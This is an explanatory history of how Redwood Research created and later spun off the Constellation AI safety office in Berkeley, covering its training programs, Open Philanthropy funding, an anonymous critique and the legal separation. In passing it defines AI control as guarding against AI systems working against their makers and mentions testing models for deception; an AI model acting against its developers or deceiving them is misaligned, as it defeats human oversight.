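# Redwood Research and the founding of the Constellation research center in Berkeley

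## How Redwood Research came to open a shared office, 2021–2022

Constellation is a research center and shared workplace in Berkeley, California, for people working on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory started in Berkeley in 2021, created Constellation and ran it alongside its own research until the two separated. More than 200 people from dozens of organizations now use the workspace each week, according to Constellation's entry in *All Employers*, a list on the job board The Impact Job.

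Redwood worked on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many early alignment researchers worried that a future system more capable than its makers might learn aims they never meant it to have, and that the makers might then be unable to correct it.

Few people worked on AI alignment in 2021. That October, Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, invited questions on a public forum in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (Buck, 2021). In their answers, Redwood's staff estimated that very roughly 100 people worked in the field, counting only those who did the work to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. About 30 worked in dedicated alignment organizations, 30 in AI companies, 30 in universities and 10 on their own. The staff guessed that another 30 to 100 people would start if the right institutions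 existed to take them in.

Shlegeris gave a similar account of the period about four years later, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. They said there was "basically MIRI", plus scattered academics and graduate students whose advisors seldom shared their worry. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an older Berkeley nonprofit where Shlegeris had worked on a technical program that MIRI had more or less given up on by then.

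### The laboratory

Redwood grew out of what Shlegeris called "another project", which he and several others dropped in mid-2021 to do empirical alignment research, running experiments on working machine learning models. They began with six or seven staff, and their first study was under way by early August, according to EA Forum's *Redwood Research*. They tried to stop a language model from ever describing an injury when it continued a piece of fan fiction. The injuries stood in for acts so harmful that a system must not commit them even once.

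By October Redwood had ten people. Nate Thomas was chief executive, Shlegeris chief technology officer and Bill Zito chief operating officer. Thomas led Redwood for two years and then, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*, became chief executive of Constellation. He also sat on Redwood's three-person board with Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that became the main funder of both Redwood and Constellation. Christiano had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI and now ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that did theoretical work on alignment.

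Shlegeris recalls wanting Redwood to become "the canonical place for AI safety researchers to go". The founders planned to double the technical staff every six months, a target he now calls foolish. They hit it once, by January 2022, and nearly hit it again by the summer, when Redwood had about 20 people including interns. Money for this kind of research was plentiful at the time. Redwood drew most of its early staff from effective altruism, a growing movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good. Anthropic, an AI company founded not long before, wanted many of the same recruits.

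### The office

Neither Redwood nor Constellation appears to have published an opening date, but the notices Redwood posted in autumn 2021 narrow it down. When Shlegeris introduced the laboratory on October 5, he mentioned that it was hiring an office operations manager but did not mention a shared office. On November 3, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021) advertised a training course at Constellation and described the office as already in use. People from MIRI, Redwood, Open Philanthropy, ARC and Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, often worked there. So the office was running within about three months of the start of Redwood's first study, and Redwood must have planned it almost from the beginning.

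On November 29, *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles* (Jack R and billzito, 2021), a short recruiting post, described applied alignment research as Redwood's primary work. The post added that Redwood also hosted and operated Constellation, which it had created "to foster knowledge-sharing and collaboration between longtermist organizations". Longtermists give great moral weight to how the far future goes, and the term covers more than AI. The post listed ARC, MIRI and Open Philanthropy as regular users of Constellation.

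Redwood, then a laboratory of perhaps a dozen people, advertised five openings in that post. Three were for Constellation: an operations manager, a "member experience manager" and a sous chef. A fourth was for a generalist who would divide their time between the office and the laboratory. Only the fifth, for research and engineering staff, was unrelated to the office.

No founder appears to have explained publicly why a new research group would open a shared office, beyond the one sentence about sharing knowledge, but the list of first users offers a clue. Redwood did not intend to do much theory itself and planned to work with theorists elsewhere. The two people it most often asked for research advice were Christiano, at ARC, and Ajeya Cotra, at Open Philanthropy. Shlegeris had previously worked at MIRI. Redwood's leaders thus already relied on or knew well all three groups named in the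 post, and a shared office gave them daily access to those groups.

Redwood's answers in October loosely suggest the same reason. The staff named three things that held alignment research back: too few tractable projects, too few people, and a lack of institutions that made it easy to coordinate. They wrote that Redwood was working on the last of these, but they had research organizations in mind and didn't mention shared offices there. There may also have been a practical reason, since a group that expects to double every six months needs spare room and can lend it to friends in the meantime. Public sources don't show how much each reason mattered.

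In April 2022, Jessica W and billzito wrote in *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles (Operations and Technical)* that "Redwood and Constellation are expanding." Redwood was looking for a head of community and an IT analyst for Constellation, along with another operations manager. The office was in downtown Berkeley, thirteen seconds from a train station by the writers' count, and Redwood provided catered lunches and dinners.

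By early 2023 Constellation covered about 30,000 square feet. Redwood, which ran it, had around ten researchers and needed far less space for itself. Staff from Open Philanthropy, ARC and OpenAI worked there, as did staff from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the wider effective altruism movement, and the Atlas Fellowship, which sought out and developed promising young people. The office therefore housed people who funded alignment research and people who recruited the next generation, as well as the researchers themselves.

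### The training programs

Redwood also used the office to bring in newcomers. Its main vehicle was the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, or MLAB, the course in the November 2021 notice. Redwood ran the first round with Lightcone from January 3 to 22, 2022, and paid for participants' travel, housing and food. The organizers had expected about 20 people and took 28. Buck and Nadeau (2022), in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, then announced a larger round of about 40 places, again at Constellation, for three weeks from mid-August. (On the podcast Shlegeris remembers a single course in December 2021 with "40 participants or something". He seems to have run the two rounds together.)

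Shlegeris modeled the machine learning course on App Academy, a US coding school he had attended at 19. Students there lived and programmed together on an office floor, and many of them badly needed a new career. He had found that people learn faster when somebody nearby can get them unstuck, and he wanted to teach machine learning with the same intensity. He designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of App Academy.

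MLAB participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week. In the first week they rebuilt a well-known image recognition network layer by layer, then loaded the settings of a trained copy into it to check that it worked. In the second week they did the same for BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. The third week covered training across many processors and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The main curriculum contained very little about alignment, which surprised some participants. Shlegeris thought that research on aligning AI systems takes the same skills as understanding them in general, so people might as well study the systems directly. Alignment came up mostly in question sessions with researchers and in casual conversation, and holding the course in a building where alignment researchers ate lunch helped with both.

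Shlegeris describes three roughly equal aims: producing good researchers for Redwood, producing them for other organizations, and helping people who would do something else useful. He attributes about 70% of the motivation to making people who were already interested better at the work and more employable, and the rest to winning over people who were not yet committed.

Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first round, although about two-thirds of the participants were students who could not yet take a job. Participants in the second round rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.2 out of 10 on average.

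Shlegeris later said that many participants, "maybe the majority", now work on AI safety. He considers that a pretty good outcome, but grants that a lot of them would have done so anyway. The organizers had strongly favored applicants who already wanted to work on alignment or in effective altruism, so the participants' later careers are weak evidence of how much the three weeks in Berkeley added. His best example of the program making a difference is a young quantitative trader who said at the time that he was very unlikely to give up his salary. When Shlegeris ran into him years later, the trader was working on safety at an AI company.

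The second program was closer to research than to teaching. In October 2022, Redwood invited 30 to 50 people to Berkeley for at least a month that winter, with pay (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022, *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which calculations inside a neural network produce a given behavior. Redwood's researchers had recently done this for one small behavior of GPT-2. Given an unfinished sentence such as "Bob and Alice went to the shop, and Alice gave an apple to", the model fills in "Bob" rather than "Alice", and the researchers had located the parts of the network responsible. They now wanted many more explanations of this kind. After a week of training, REMIX participants would split into small groups, and each group would try to explain a behavior and test its explanation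 with causal scrubbing, a Redwood method that can show that an explanation is wrong but cannot prove one right.

Redwood ran REMIX to get research findings, to train and perhaps hire the participants, and to practice running a very large joint project in case alignment ever required one. Shlegeris wrote in the announcement that the findings alone might not justify the effort. He explained that Redwood had picked behaviors that looked easy to explain, while most of what language models do is probably many small correlations with no neat mechanism behind them. Redwood therefore went ahead partly because of "more boring, capacity-building considerations".

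Shlegeris grew steadily more skeptical of interpretability research while the program was running. During a week's break around December 2022, he paced an empty classroom, asking himself whether it deserved so much of Redwood's effort. Greenblatt recalls that the two of them had soured on it even before REMIX began. Redwood moved away from the field over the following months, and on the podcast Shlegeris and Greenblatt largely agree that it should not have gone into interpretability at all. REMIX had other purposes too, including training, and there is some evidence that it succeeded at that, though part of the benefit went to another employer.

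### ARC Evals

That employer was ARC Evals, a team inside Christiano's center that tested what advanced AI models could do. It later became the independent organization METR. Its leader, Beth Barnes, took MLAB herself, and Shlegeris cites her as an example of the third kind of participant he had hoped for, someone whose work was not quite alignment research but who would do it better if they knew more machine learning.

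ARC Evals worked from Constellation while it was getting started, so it did not have to find and run its own office. It then recruited from the people Redwood had drawn to Berkeley. By spring 2023, three of its employees and two people on work trials had come through MLAB, REMIX, or a job or job application at Redwood, more than from any other single source. Five people was a lot for such a young team. The count is specific, though it comes from someone at ARC Evals who acknowledged being socially very close to Redwood.

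It is harder to say how much the office itself contributed to this. ARC had been among Constellation's first users and its head sat on Redwood's board, so ARC Evals had an introduction long before it needed office space. The recruits came through Redwood's courses and hiring rounds, which Redwood could have run without sharing its office. The office did clearly give the team a place to work when it had none.

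## Who paid for Constellation, and what critics said, up to 2023

Donations paid for nearly all of Constellation, and most came from Open Philanthropy, whose staff used the office. Much of what is publicly known about this comes from a critique of Redwood that an anonymous group writing as Omega published on the Effective Altruism Forum at the end of March 2023. One of the critique's two main writers was an AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience. The other had no technical background but knew the effective altruism movement. They thought using their names would be professionally unwise. They wrote mainly about Redwood's research and management, but also about the office's funding and atmosphere.

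### The grants

Omega counted just over $21 million in grants to Redwood: $20 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The group attributed $7 million, a third of the total, to Constellation and the other $14 million to Redwood's own work. Thomas confirmed the share in a comment, telling readers who were judging Redwood's research against the full $20 million that around a third of it was for running the office.

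The funders' records come close to these sums. Open Philanthropy made four grants in 2021 that totaled $9.42 million, which Omega described as a single grant of $10 million. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy gave another $10.7 million, meant to last 18 months, which Omega also rounded to $10 million. Open Philanthropy's total was therefore $20.12 million, while Omega's figures add up to $20 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists $1,274,000 for Redwood, the largest grant in that round. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who chooses grants with help from the fund's advisers.

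Omega's total was probably too low, though. ProPublica's summary of Redwood's tax returns, *Redwood Research Group Inc*, lists $25.9 million in contributions for 2021 and 2022 together.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $9,420,000 | $10,700,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | none known | $1,274,000 |
| Contributions Redwood reported | $13,900,000 | $11,974,000 |
| Difference | $4,480,000 | $0 |

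The 2022 figures match exactly, so the whole gap is from 2021, when Redwood received $4.48 million from one or more sources that Omega did not identify. With that money included, Open Philanthropy still supplied about 78% of Redwood's contributions over the two years, compared with the 94% implied by Omega's list.

Omega also mentioned $6.6 million that the FTX Future Fund had granted to Redwood but never paid. The fund was the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The fund's team resigned on November 10 and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Omega's statement is the only source for the $6.6 million figure. Redwood does not appear in *ftx grants*, a copy of the fund's public grant list from July 2022, perhaps because the fund promised the money later or never announced the grant. Redwood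 saw a draft of the critique before publication and does not seem to have disputed the figure.

The grants from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn were all for general support, which left Redwood to divide the money between the laboratory and the office, and this makes it hard to work out what Constellation cost. Redwood had spent about $15.1 million in total by the end of 2022. A third of that is about $5 million, so Omega's $7 million probably includes money that Redwood had received but not yet spent. If the office took a third of Redwood's spending in 2022, it cost about $4.3 million that year. Redwood paid its "Head of Constellation Operations" about $234,000 in 2022.

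The organizations that used the office seem to have paid little toward it. Omega reported that Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for its space, but Redwood's tax returns show only $75,894 in income besides contributions in 2022, less than 1% of what it spent, and about $638,000 in 2023, or 5% of spending. Unless Redwood recorded its tenants' payments in some other way, such as by subtracting them from its costs, grants covered most of the office's costs.

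### The funder in the building

Open Philanthropy was therefore both Redwood's main donor and its tenant. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation* (2023), which announced a further $3 million for the office that June, confirms that some of the funder's staff worked there. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, sat on Redwood's board. Omega added that some of Redwood's leaders had, or had once had, close personal relationships with Open Philanthropy grantmakers. The group suspected that weak checks on these conflicts of interest had helped Redwood get so much money so early.

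This could distort a grantmaker's judgment, because people find it hard to turn down someone they eat lunch with, and a grantmaker who works in an office has a personal interest in keeping it open. Omega stressed that Redwood had little reason to write up its research for outsiders, because its main funder could hear about it in person. Omega believed that a significant fraction of the research was never shared outside the building, which made it hard for outsiders to check whether the funder had judged it well. Laboratories elsewhere had to persuade the same grantmakers without daily contact.

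None of this proves that any grant was a mistake, or that Open Philanthropy would have given less without these ties. Omega did not establish whether the personal relationships overlapped with the funding decisions, or whether the grantmakers concerned took part in them. One reader asked for those details. Another thought the board seat counted in Open Philanthropy's favor, since funders often take seats to oversee how their money is used, and FTX's investors had been criticized for not doing so.

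Thomas's reply partly supports that second reader. He said Redwood's most important mistake was growing too quickly, and recalled that Karnofsky and Cotra had raised concerns about it with him several times. He went ahead because he worried that waiting for a clearer plan would slow Redwood's learning and deny people a chance to contribute. Open Philanthropy's staff were therefore close enough to Redwood to spot a real problem, but they did not prevent it. Thomas's reply did not address the conflicts of interest, and another reader complained about the omission.

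Readers also argued about whether Redwood's funding had hurt other laboratories. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted it, because he understood that Open Philanthropy had more money than it could place and that its grantmakers were short of time to evaluate proposals. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, answered that Redwood had also used grantmakers' time, probably more than most grantees had. He was disappointed that Open Philanthropy had not funded some academics he considered obvious choices, and suspected a bias against academia. One of its grantmakers replied that nobody had rejected those academics, but that applications from groups hit by the FTX collapse had taken priority. The grantmaker regretted not contacting at least a few of the academics sooner.

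The overlap on the board continued after the dispute. Karnofsky left in November 2023, but another Open Philanthropy employee had joined by then and stayed until August 2024, according to ProPublica.

### Value for money

Omega mainly criticized Redwood for producing too little for the funding it received. The group blamed a shortage of senior machine learning researchers and abrupt changes of direction, after which staff lost their jobs. About ten people had left by then. In a later comment, Omega estimated that Redwood could have done at least the same research for $4 million to $8 million over two years. Omega also relayed a Constellation member's complaint about lax spending, including bills of more than $10,000 for unused servers.

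Omega put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times that of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that received about $3 million a year. That ratio appears to include the share of Redwood's funding that went to the Constellation office. Subtracting a third for the office leaves Redwood's 2022 spending at about $8.5 million, somewhat under three times the Berkeley group's funding. Thomas agreed that Redwood's output was too low but disputed other parts of the critique. He considered causal scrubbing Redwood's most significant work, while Omega had been more impressed by the study of how GPT-2 completes sentences about Bob and Alice. He also denied that Redwood had started its first project without understanding earlier research.

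### Complaints about the office

Omega based its account of Constellation's atmosphere on conversations with people it did not name. More than ten, five of them Constellation members, described pressure to conform or defer to others, for example in lunchtime conversation. Between five and ten, including two or three members, felt that people saw them more as potential dates than as colleagues, in and outside the office. Omega also wrote that "multiple" people felt uncomfortable visiting because of an unhealthy work culture and a lack of gender and racial diversity. These counts may overlap, and Omega did not report how many others it had asked. Constellation then served people from roughly 20 organizations, so a handful of members is too small a sample to show how common such feelings were.

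Omega's complaint about deference at first referred only to social pressure "to defer or act a certain way". A commenter using the name Larks called this so broad as to be effectively meaningless, since every workplace puts some pressure on people, such as to wipe down the exercise machines. Omega conceded that the claim was hard to judge, and said that people felt they had to behave as they thought funders and senior leaders wanted. Omega believed this was more pronounced at Constellation than at Open Philanthropy's own offices or Lightcone's.

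The revised complaint is more plausible because it fits what is known about who worked there. A junior researcher at Constellation could easily have lunch with someone who might later decide on their grant or job application. That researcher might well hold back an unpopular opinion even if nobody senior wanted them to.

By contrast, the ARC Evals employee who had praised Redwood's courses said she felt very comfortable at Constellation, and had never felt that she needed to defer or that anyone valued her for her dating potential over her ideas. She added that her comfort might not be strong evidence about other people's, because she was happy to hold her ground and sometimes didn't notice things that bothered others.

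Omega accepted that Redwood had not caused the shortage of women in AI safety, but argued that Redwood's culture made it worse and that Redwood's leaders did not treat it as urgent. Redwood privately told Omega that it disagreed with this description of its leaders' priorities. The ARC Evals employee opposed any pressure on Constellation to balance its numbers of men and women. She had been in places that hired many women for non-technical jobs to improve the ratio, and people there assumed that any woman was non-technical.

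Omega also wanted better ways for people to complain. Zito, who helped run Constellation, replied that its staff cared a lot about making the place welcoming, and he invited criticism by email. Nanda, who said he liked Constellation a lot, suggested an anonymous form. Zito answered that members already had one but that it was not set up for outsiders. Some of the people Omega had heard from were not members.

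Omega's last concern was Redwood's power as a gatekeeper. Redwood ran both MLAB and an office where newcomers could meet funders and employers, so its practices mattered more than an ordinary employer's. Omega reported that a speaker at a machine learning camp in Berkeley that winter had told participants that the best thing to aim for was a job at Redwood. ARC Evals had benefited from Redwood's position, getting desks and recruits through it. That benefit is compatible with Omega's concern, because an office that chooses its members may hold back the people it doesn't admit.

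### Corrections and a missing sequel

Omega began correcting the critique almost at once. On March 31 the group clarified that its complaints about atmosphere concerned Constellation, not Lightcone's office. It then checked the passage with the main contributor and separated events at Constellation from its members' conduct elsewhere. It removed a complaint about unwelcome flirting because the incident had not happened at Constellation. The group also corrected a claim that Open Philanthropy had given no other nonprofit laboratory as much as Redwood. Omega had overlooked a $30 million grant in 2017 to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

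The main writer later admitted to not scrutinizing some contributions to the series *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs* thoroughly enough before publication. The financial claims have held up fairly well against public records, but the complaints about the office needed the most correction, and outsiders cannot check them. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* objects to the series on principle. It accepts that anonymity can serve whistleblowers, but defends a right to face one's accuser and warns that anonymous attacks on an organization's competence or character invite abuse.

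The Redwood critique promised a separate post on Constellation and Open Philanthropy, but that post seems never to have appeared. Omega's second critique, in June 2023, was about Conjecture, another AI safety company, and the group then announced that the next would be about Anthropic. *Omega's Shortform* later described "a short break from writing criticisms" after the first two. The account's list of posts contains only those two critiques and a general introduction. Zito had put off a detailed response until he could read the promised post, so he never had occasion to give one.

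## Constellation becomes a separate organization, 2023–2024

Constellation separated from Redwood within about a year of Omega's critique. In June 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave $3 million toward the office, it still described Constellation as "a project of Redwood Research". In April 2024 Open Philanthropy gave another $3.2 million, this time to "an independent research center". Neither organization seems to have announced the change, but according to their tax returns, most of it happened in the second half of 2023.

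### The new corporation

Until 2023, Constellation was a name for part of Redwood. Redwood employed the staff, signed the contracts and received the grants. Its board had the final say, and Redwood would have been liable for any debts the office ran up. In 2023 a new nonprofit corporation, Constellation Research Center, began taking over these roles one by one. It could hire people, hold money and sign a lease in its own name, and its directors owed their duties to it rather than to Redwood. *Constellation Research Center*, an entry in Cause IQ's directory of nonprofits, lists 13 employees in the corporation's first year.

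Salaries are the best clue to when this happened. Constellation probably took over the salary of James Bregan, Redwood's former "Head of Constellation Operations", in August 2023 and Thomas's in September. According to ProPublica, Redwood paid Thomas $183,333 in 2023, exactly eight months of a $275,000 salary, and Bregan $145,833, exactly seven months of a $250,000 salary. A "related organization" paid Thomas a further $91,091 and Bregan $103,953. Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc*, a summary of the new corporation's returns, lists the same two amounts, so the related organization was Constellation. In 2024 Constellation paid Thomas about $275,000 and Bregan about $250,000.

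Redwood also gave the new corporation $4,341,360 that year, as part of what the filing calls "the grant of the Constellation program from Redwood". This was 89% of the contributions Constellation received in 2023. It included money Redwood had received on condition that it go to Constellation, much of which was probably Open Philanthropy's $3 million from June. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to Redwood had been for general support, with no fixed share for the office. The June grant was for the office alone, which made it easier to decide what Constellation should take with it.

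The IRS recognized Constellation as a tax-exempt public charity in January 2024, according to Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*, a profile under the corporation's current name. Constellation did not have to wait for the ruling to begin operating, because a new charity can operate while its application is pending and approval usually applies retroactively to the date of formation. The ruling mattered more to donors, since a cautious foundation would have preferred to give through Redwood, which was already exempt, until Constellation had its own exemption. Open Philanthropy made its April grant three months after the ruling.

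The lease is harder to trace, because no public source names the tenant. Redwood ended 2021, 2022 and 2023 with liabilities of roughly $3 million to $3.7 million, and ended 2024 with only $63,000. Constellation's assets grew by about $13.8 million during 2024, which was more than its revenue, so it must have taken on liabilities. Under accounting rules, a long lease generally counts as both an asset and a liability. A lease that passed from Redwood to Constellation in 2024 would explain both changes, but so might other debts, or grants that Constellation had received in advance. If Redwood did transfer the lease in 2024, it stayed responsible for the building for some months after Constellation had its own staff.

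Constellation also became responsible for its own paperwork. In February 2025 California's charity registry listed it as delinquent, which meant it was not supposed to operate or raise money for charitable purposes in the state. Such a listing usually results from late or missing forms or fees, and the state had not revoked Constellation's tax status.

### Who led the two organizations

Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, succeeded Thomas as its chief executive in 2023. Thomas became chief executive of Constellation but also chaired Redwood's board, a role that was unpaid in 2024. Constellation also paid Bregan's salary while he served as Redwood's unpaid secretary and treasurer. After Cotra left Redwood's board in August 2024, its remaining directors were Thomas, Shlegeris and Ammon Bartram.

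Zito's role is less clear. He had been Redwood's chief operating officer and earned about $274,000 in 2022. In 2023 Redwood paid him $78,138 and Constellation paid him $50,341, together less than half his 2022 pay, so he must have gone part-time or left during the year. Neither organization listed him among its officers and best-paid staff in 2024, so he apparently did not stay at Constellation to run it.

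Constellation brought in people from outside Redwood's leadership. Its returns for both years list Tyler Storlie and Eli Rose, neither of whom appears on Redwood's returns. They received little or no pay, so they may have been outside directors.

US charities must report what their officers earn from related organizations, which broadly means any organization that controls the charity, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same people. Redwood reported such pay for Thomas, Bregan and Zito in 2023, so it considered Constellation related at that point. Cause IQ lists Constellation as a "subordinate organization" of Redwood but does not explain the label. For 2024, however, Redwood reported no pay from related organizations for Thomas or Bregan, even though Constellation paid them more than $500,000 between them. Unless this was an oversight, Redwood no longer regarded the two organizations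 as under common control.

Open Philanthropy's word "independent" therefore seems right for Constellation's legal position in 2024, but less so for the people involved. If Redwood and Constellation had disagreed over desk space or money, Thomas would have had a duty to both. He could have stepped back from such decisions, as directors with a conflict of interest normally do, but no public record shows whether such a conflict ever arose. The separation also did not make Constellation independent of its main funder.

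Redwood and Constellation also both claim MLAB as part of their history. Constellation's *Head of Programs*, a job advertisement from around January 2025, lists MLAB as one of Constellation's own programs, run "in partnership with Redwood Research". According to the advertisement, more than 20% of MLAB's graduates went on to full-time AI safety jobs at top organizations. Shlegeris's estimate was higher, "maybe the majority", but he was counting anyone who now works on AI safety.

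Thomas has since stepped down as Constellation's chief executive. The Org, a directory of company staff, lists him as a founder and adviser. The organization now calls itself Constellation Institute, and its staff page lists Nicole Ross as interim chief executive. She previously led its work on bringing people in the field together, and before that worked at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

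### Money and size

Within a year of the separation Constellation was much the larger of the two organizations.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood: revenue | $12.0 million | $10.0 million | $0.02 million |
| Redwood: spending | $12.8 million | $12.6 million | $2.9 million |
| Redwood: assets at year's end | $14.0 million | $12.0 million | $6.6 million |
| Constellation: revenue | part of Redwood | $6.0 million | $12.6 million |
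| Constellation: spending | part of Redwood | $2.8 million | not available |
| Constellation: assets at year's end | part of Redwood | $4.5 million | $18.3 million |

The 2023 column counts the $4.3 million transfer twice, as spending by Redwood and as revenue for Constellation. Excluding the transfer, Redwood spent about $8.2 million that year, and the two organizations together spent about $11.1 million, less than Redwood alone had spent in 2022. The combined operation was shrinking when the two separated, because the laboratory was losing staff faster than the office was growing.

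Redwood employed 38 people at some point in 2022, according to Intellispect, another nonprofit directory, a number that includes those who ran the office. By late 2023 it had four full-time staff. Fabien Roger left in July 2024, and for a time only Shlegeris and Greenblatt remained. Redwood received less than $10,000 in contributions that year and operated on its savings.

Constellation's costs seem to have risen. If it began paying its own expenses in August 2023, it spent about $560,000 a month for the rest of the year. The office had cost Redwood perhaps $360,000 a month in 2022, based on Omega's figures. Some of the difference may be the one-time expense of setting up a new organization.

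The office's users also seem to have begun paying a substantial share of its costs. Constellation earned $1.06 million from services in 2023, equal to 38% of its spending. The filings do not itemize this income, but it most likely came from payments for workspace, since Constellation's main service was its research center. Redwood had reported no service income in 2022 and $344,000 in 2023.

Most of the money still came from Open Philanthropy. In June 2024 it made two more grants, totaling $16.75 million. Together with the grants of June 2023 and April 2024, these brought its support for Constellation to $22.95 million, more than the $20.12 million it had given Redwood in 2021 and 2022 for the laboratory and the office combined.

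Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions don't say how long the money had to last, and the grants may cover quite different periods, so these totals don't show that Constellation's budget grew fivefold in a year. If spent in one year, $16.75 million would be almost four times the office's estimated cost in 2022, but spread over three years it would be only about 30% more per year. Constellation's accounts suggest the longer period. The grants of April and June 2024 add up to $19.95 million, but Constellation's revenue from all sources that year was only $12.6 million (Holdings gives $13.1 million). At least a third of the grant money must have counted toward later years or depended on conditions that Constellation had not yet met.

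The purpose of the grants also changed, from funding a shared office to funding an institution with its own programs. Open Philanthropy filed the June 2023 grant under "Coworking Space", for an office whose users worked on "improving the long-run future of humanity". The April 2024 grant was for general support and came from Open Philanthropy's budget for risks from advanced AI. The June 2024 grants came from its budget for drawing more people into work on global catastrophic risks. They covered research, workshops on AI alignment, residencies and fellowships, some of which Constellation had announced in October 2023.

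### Why they separated

Neither Redwood nor Constellation appears to have given a public reason for the split. On their podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss Redwood's history at length, including its shrinking staff, but don't explain the split. Any explanation is therefore an inference from what the leaders said at the time.

Thomas and Shlegeris most likely separated Constellation from Redwood because they wanted Redwood to be smaller and to do one thing. In 2021, when Redwood was setting up an office with its own chef, Thomas had written that organizations probably need to focus closely on alignment research to produce a lot of it, and he cited the standard advice to startups that focus matters most. By spring 2023 he thought Redwood's most important error was growing too fast. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that Thomas and Shlegeris decided around then that Redwood had too many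 people. An office for about 20 organizations was an odd thing for a research group of four to run, and it needed a full-time leader. Thomas had managed people and money while Shlegeris concentrated on research, so the division of jobs between them was natural.

Separate accounts also prevented people from confusing the laboratory's budget with the office's, as some of Omega's readers had. A separate board might have eased Omega's worry about one laboratory controlling the building where its rivals for staff and funding worked. If that was an aim, though, it is strange that Thomas continued to chair Redwood's board.

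Redwood's uncertain future probably did not cause the split. Shlegeris and Greenblatt seriously considered dissolving Redwood and joining AI companies, where they hoped to apply their new work on AI control, meaning methods for keeping AI systems from doing harm even if those systems are working against their makers. By their account, they considered this after finishing their first paper on the subject in late 2023, when Constellation already had its own payroll. But because of the separation, they could have closed Redwood without closing the office.

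## Visiting researchers, fellowships and the center since the separation

In October 2023, while Constellation was taking over its own payroll, it announced two winter programs with about 20 places each. The Visiting Researcher Program would bring people who already worked on AI safety to the Berkeley office from January 8 to March 1, 2024, to continue their own projects. The Astra Fellowship would pair newer researchers with experienced advisors from January 8 to April 1. Constellation cited MLAB and REMIX as forerunners and said that more than 15 people from those programs worked across seven organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood. It especially encouraged women and underrepresented minorities to apply, about seven months after Omega had criticized the office's lack of diversity.

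### The visiting program

Constellation paid for the visiting researchers' travel and housing and gave them desks. It hoped they would exchange ideas with the office's regular users and find collaborators. According to *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation due June 13*, the 2025 call for applicants, collaborations usually begin when someone talks about their work over lunch and somebody else has an idea or offers to help. The organizers wanted people from outside the San Francisco Bay Area who had not spent much time in the office, and who presumably had the most to gain from these conversations.

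The program soon outgrew its first round, and Constellation later wrote in a job advertisement that it had hosted more than 100 visiting fellows in 2024, each for three months or longer. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellows*, they included Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and Sarah Schwettmann, an MIT scientist who works on automating interpretability research. Among the fellows working on law and policy, Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer, studied how liability and insurance could push language model developers to behave responsibly, and Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, outlined infrastructure that might help people use AI agents safely.

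The program, now called the Visiting Fellowship, lasts three to six months and takes a new group every quarter. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* sets out the terms for 2026. Fellows must work full-time on AI safety and come in at least three days a week on average, but no activities are compulsory. Constellation covers housing, travel and weekday lunches and dinners. It pays no stipend, so most fellows need a salary or grant from elsewhere, although it may arrange a paid residency for someone who can't afford to come. Nobody can stay more than six months in any two years, which keeps desks free for new people.

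Alex Mallen's account is the most useful evidence that a visit can change a career. He came in 2024 while working for EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory. His research there was on getting capable AI systems to reveal what they know when human oversight is limited. He now works at Redwood. In a testimonial in Constellation's *Programs*, he writes that without the visit he probably wouldn't have moved to Berkeley long-term or gotten the Redwood job, "at least not within the year following Visiting Fellows." By his account, then, the visit may only have made these changes happen sooner. Constellation also chose which testimonials to print, and one case can't show how often this happens among 100 fellows a year.

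### Astra and its rival

Astra fellows needed and received more support than the visitors. Constellation provided housing, local transport and meals. AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, gave each accepted applicant $15,000 to live on during ten weeks of independent research. Each advisor decided when and how to meet their fellows, though most often worked in the office. Constellation also planned talks by senior researchers, social events and chances to get feedback, and said it might offer tutoring to fellows who wanted to work through the MLAB curriculum before they arrived.

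Applicants could also consider MATS, a larger mentoring program for AI safety researchers that ran at about the same time. Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans were mentoring in both programs. When a reader of the announcement asked how to choose, the organizers replied that MATS expected 50 to 60 participants that winter and had already run three rounds. It had research coaches, a full seminar program and a four-month extension, and it aimed to train people to lead their own research. Its alumni had founded several organizations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

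Astra was a better choice than MATS for AI governance, where MATS had no mentors that winter, and for the ethics of AI. Only Astra worked with ARC Evals, or with Open Philanthropy staff such as Cotra, who studied broad questions about how AI might develop. Most of these advantages came from the office, where ARC Evals and Open Philanthropy already had people. Without those neighbors, a new program would have struggled to recruit such advisors in its first year.

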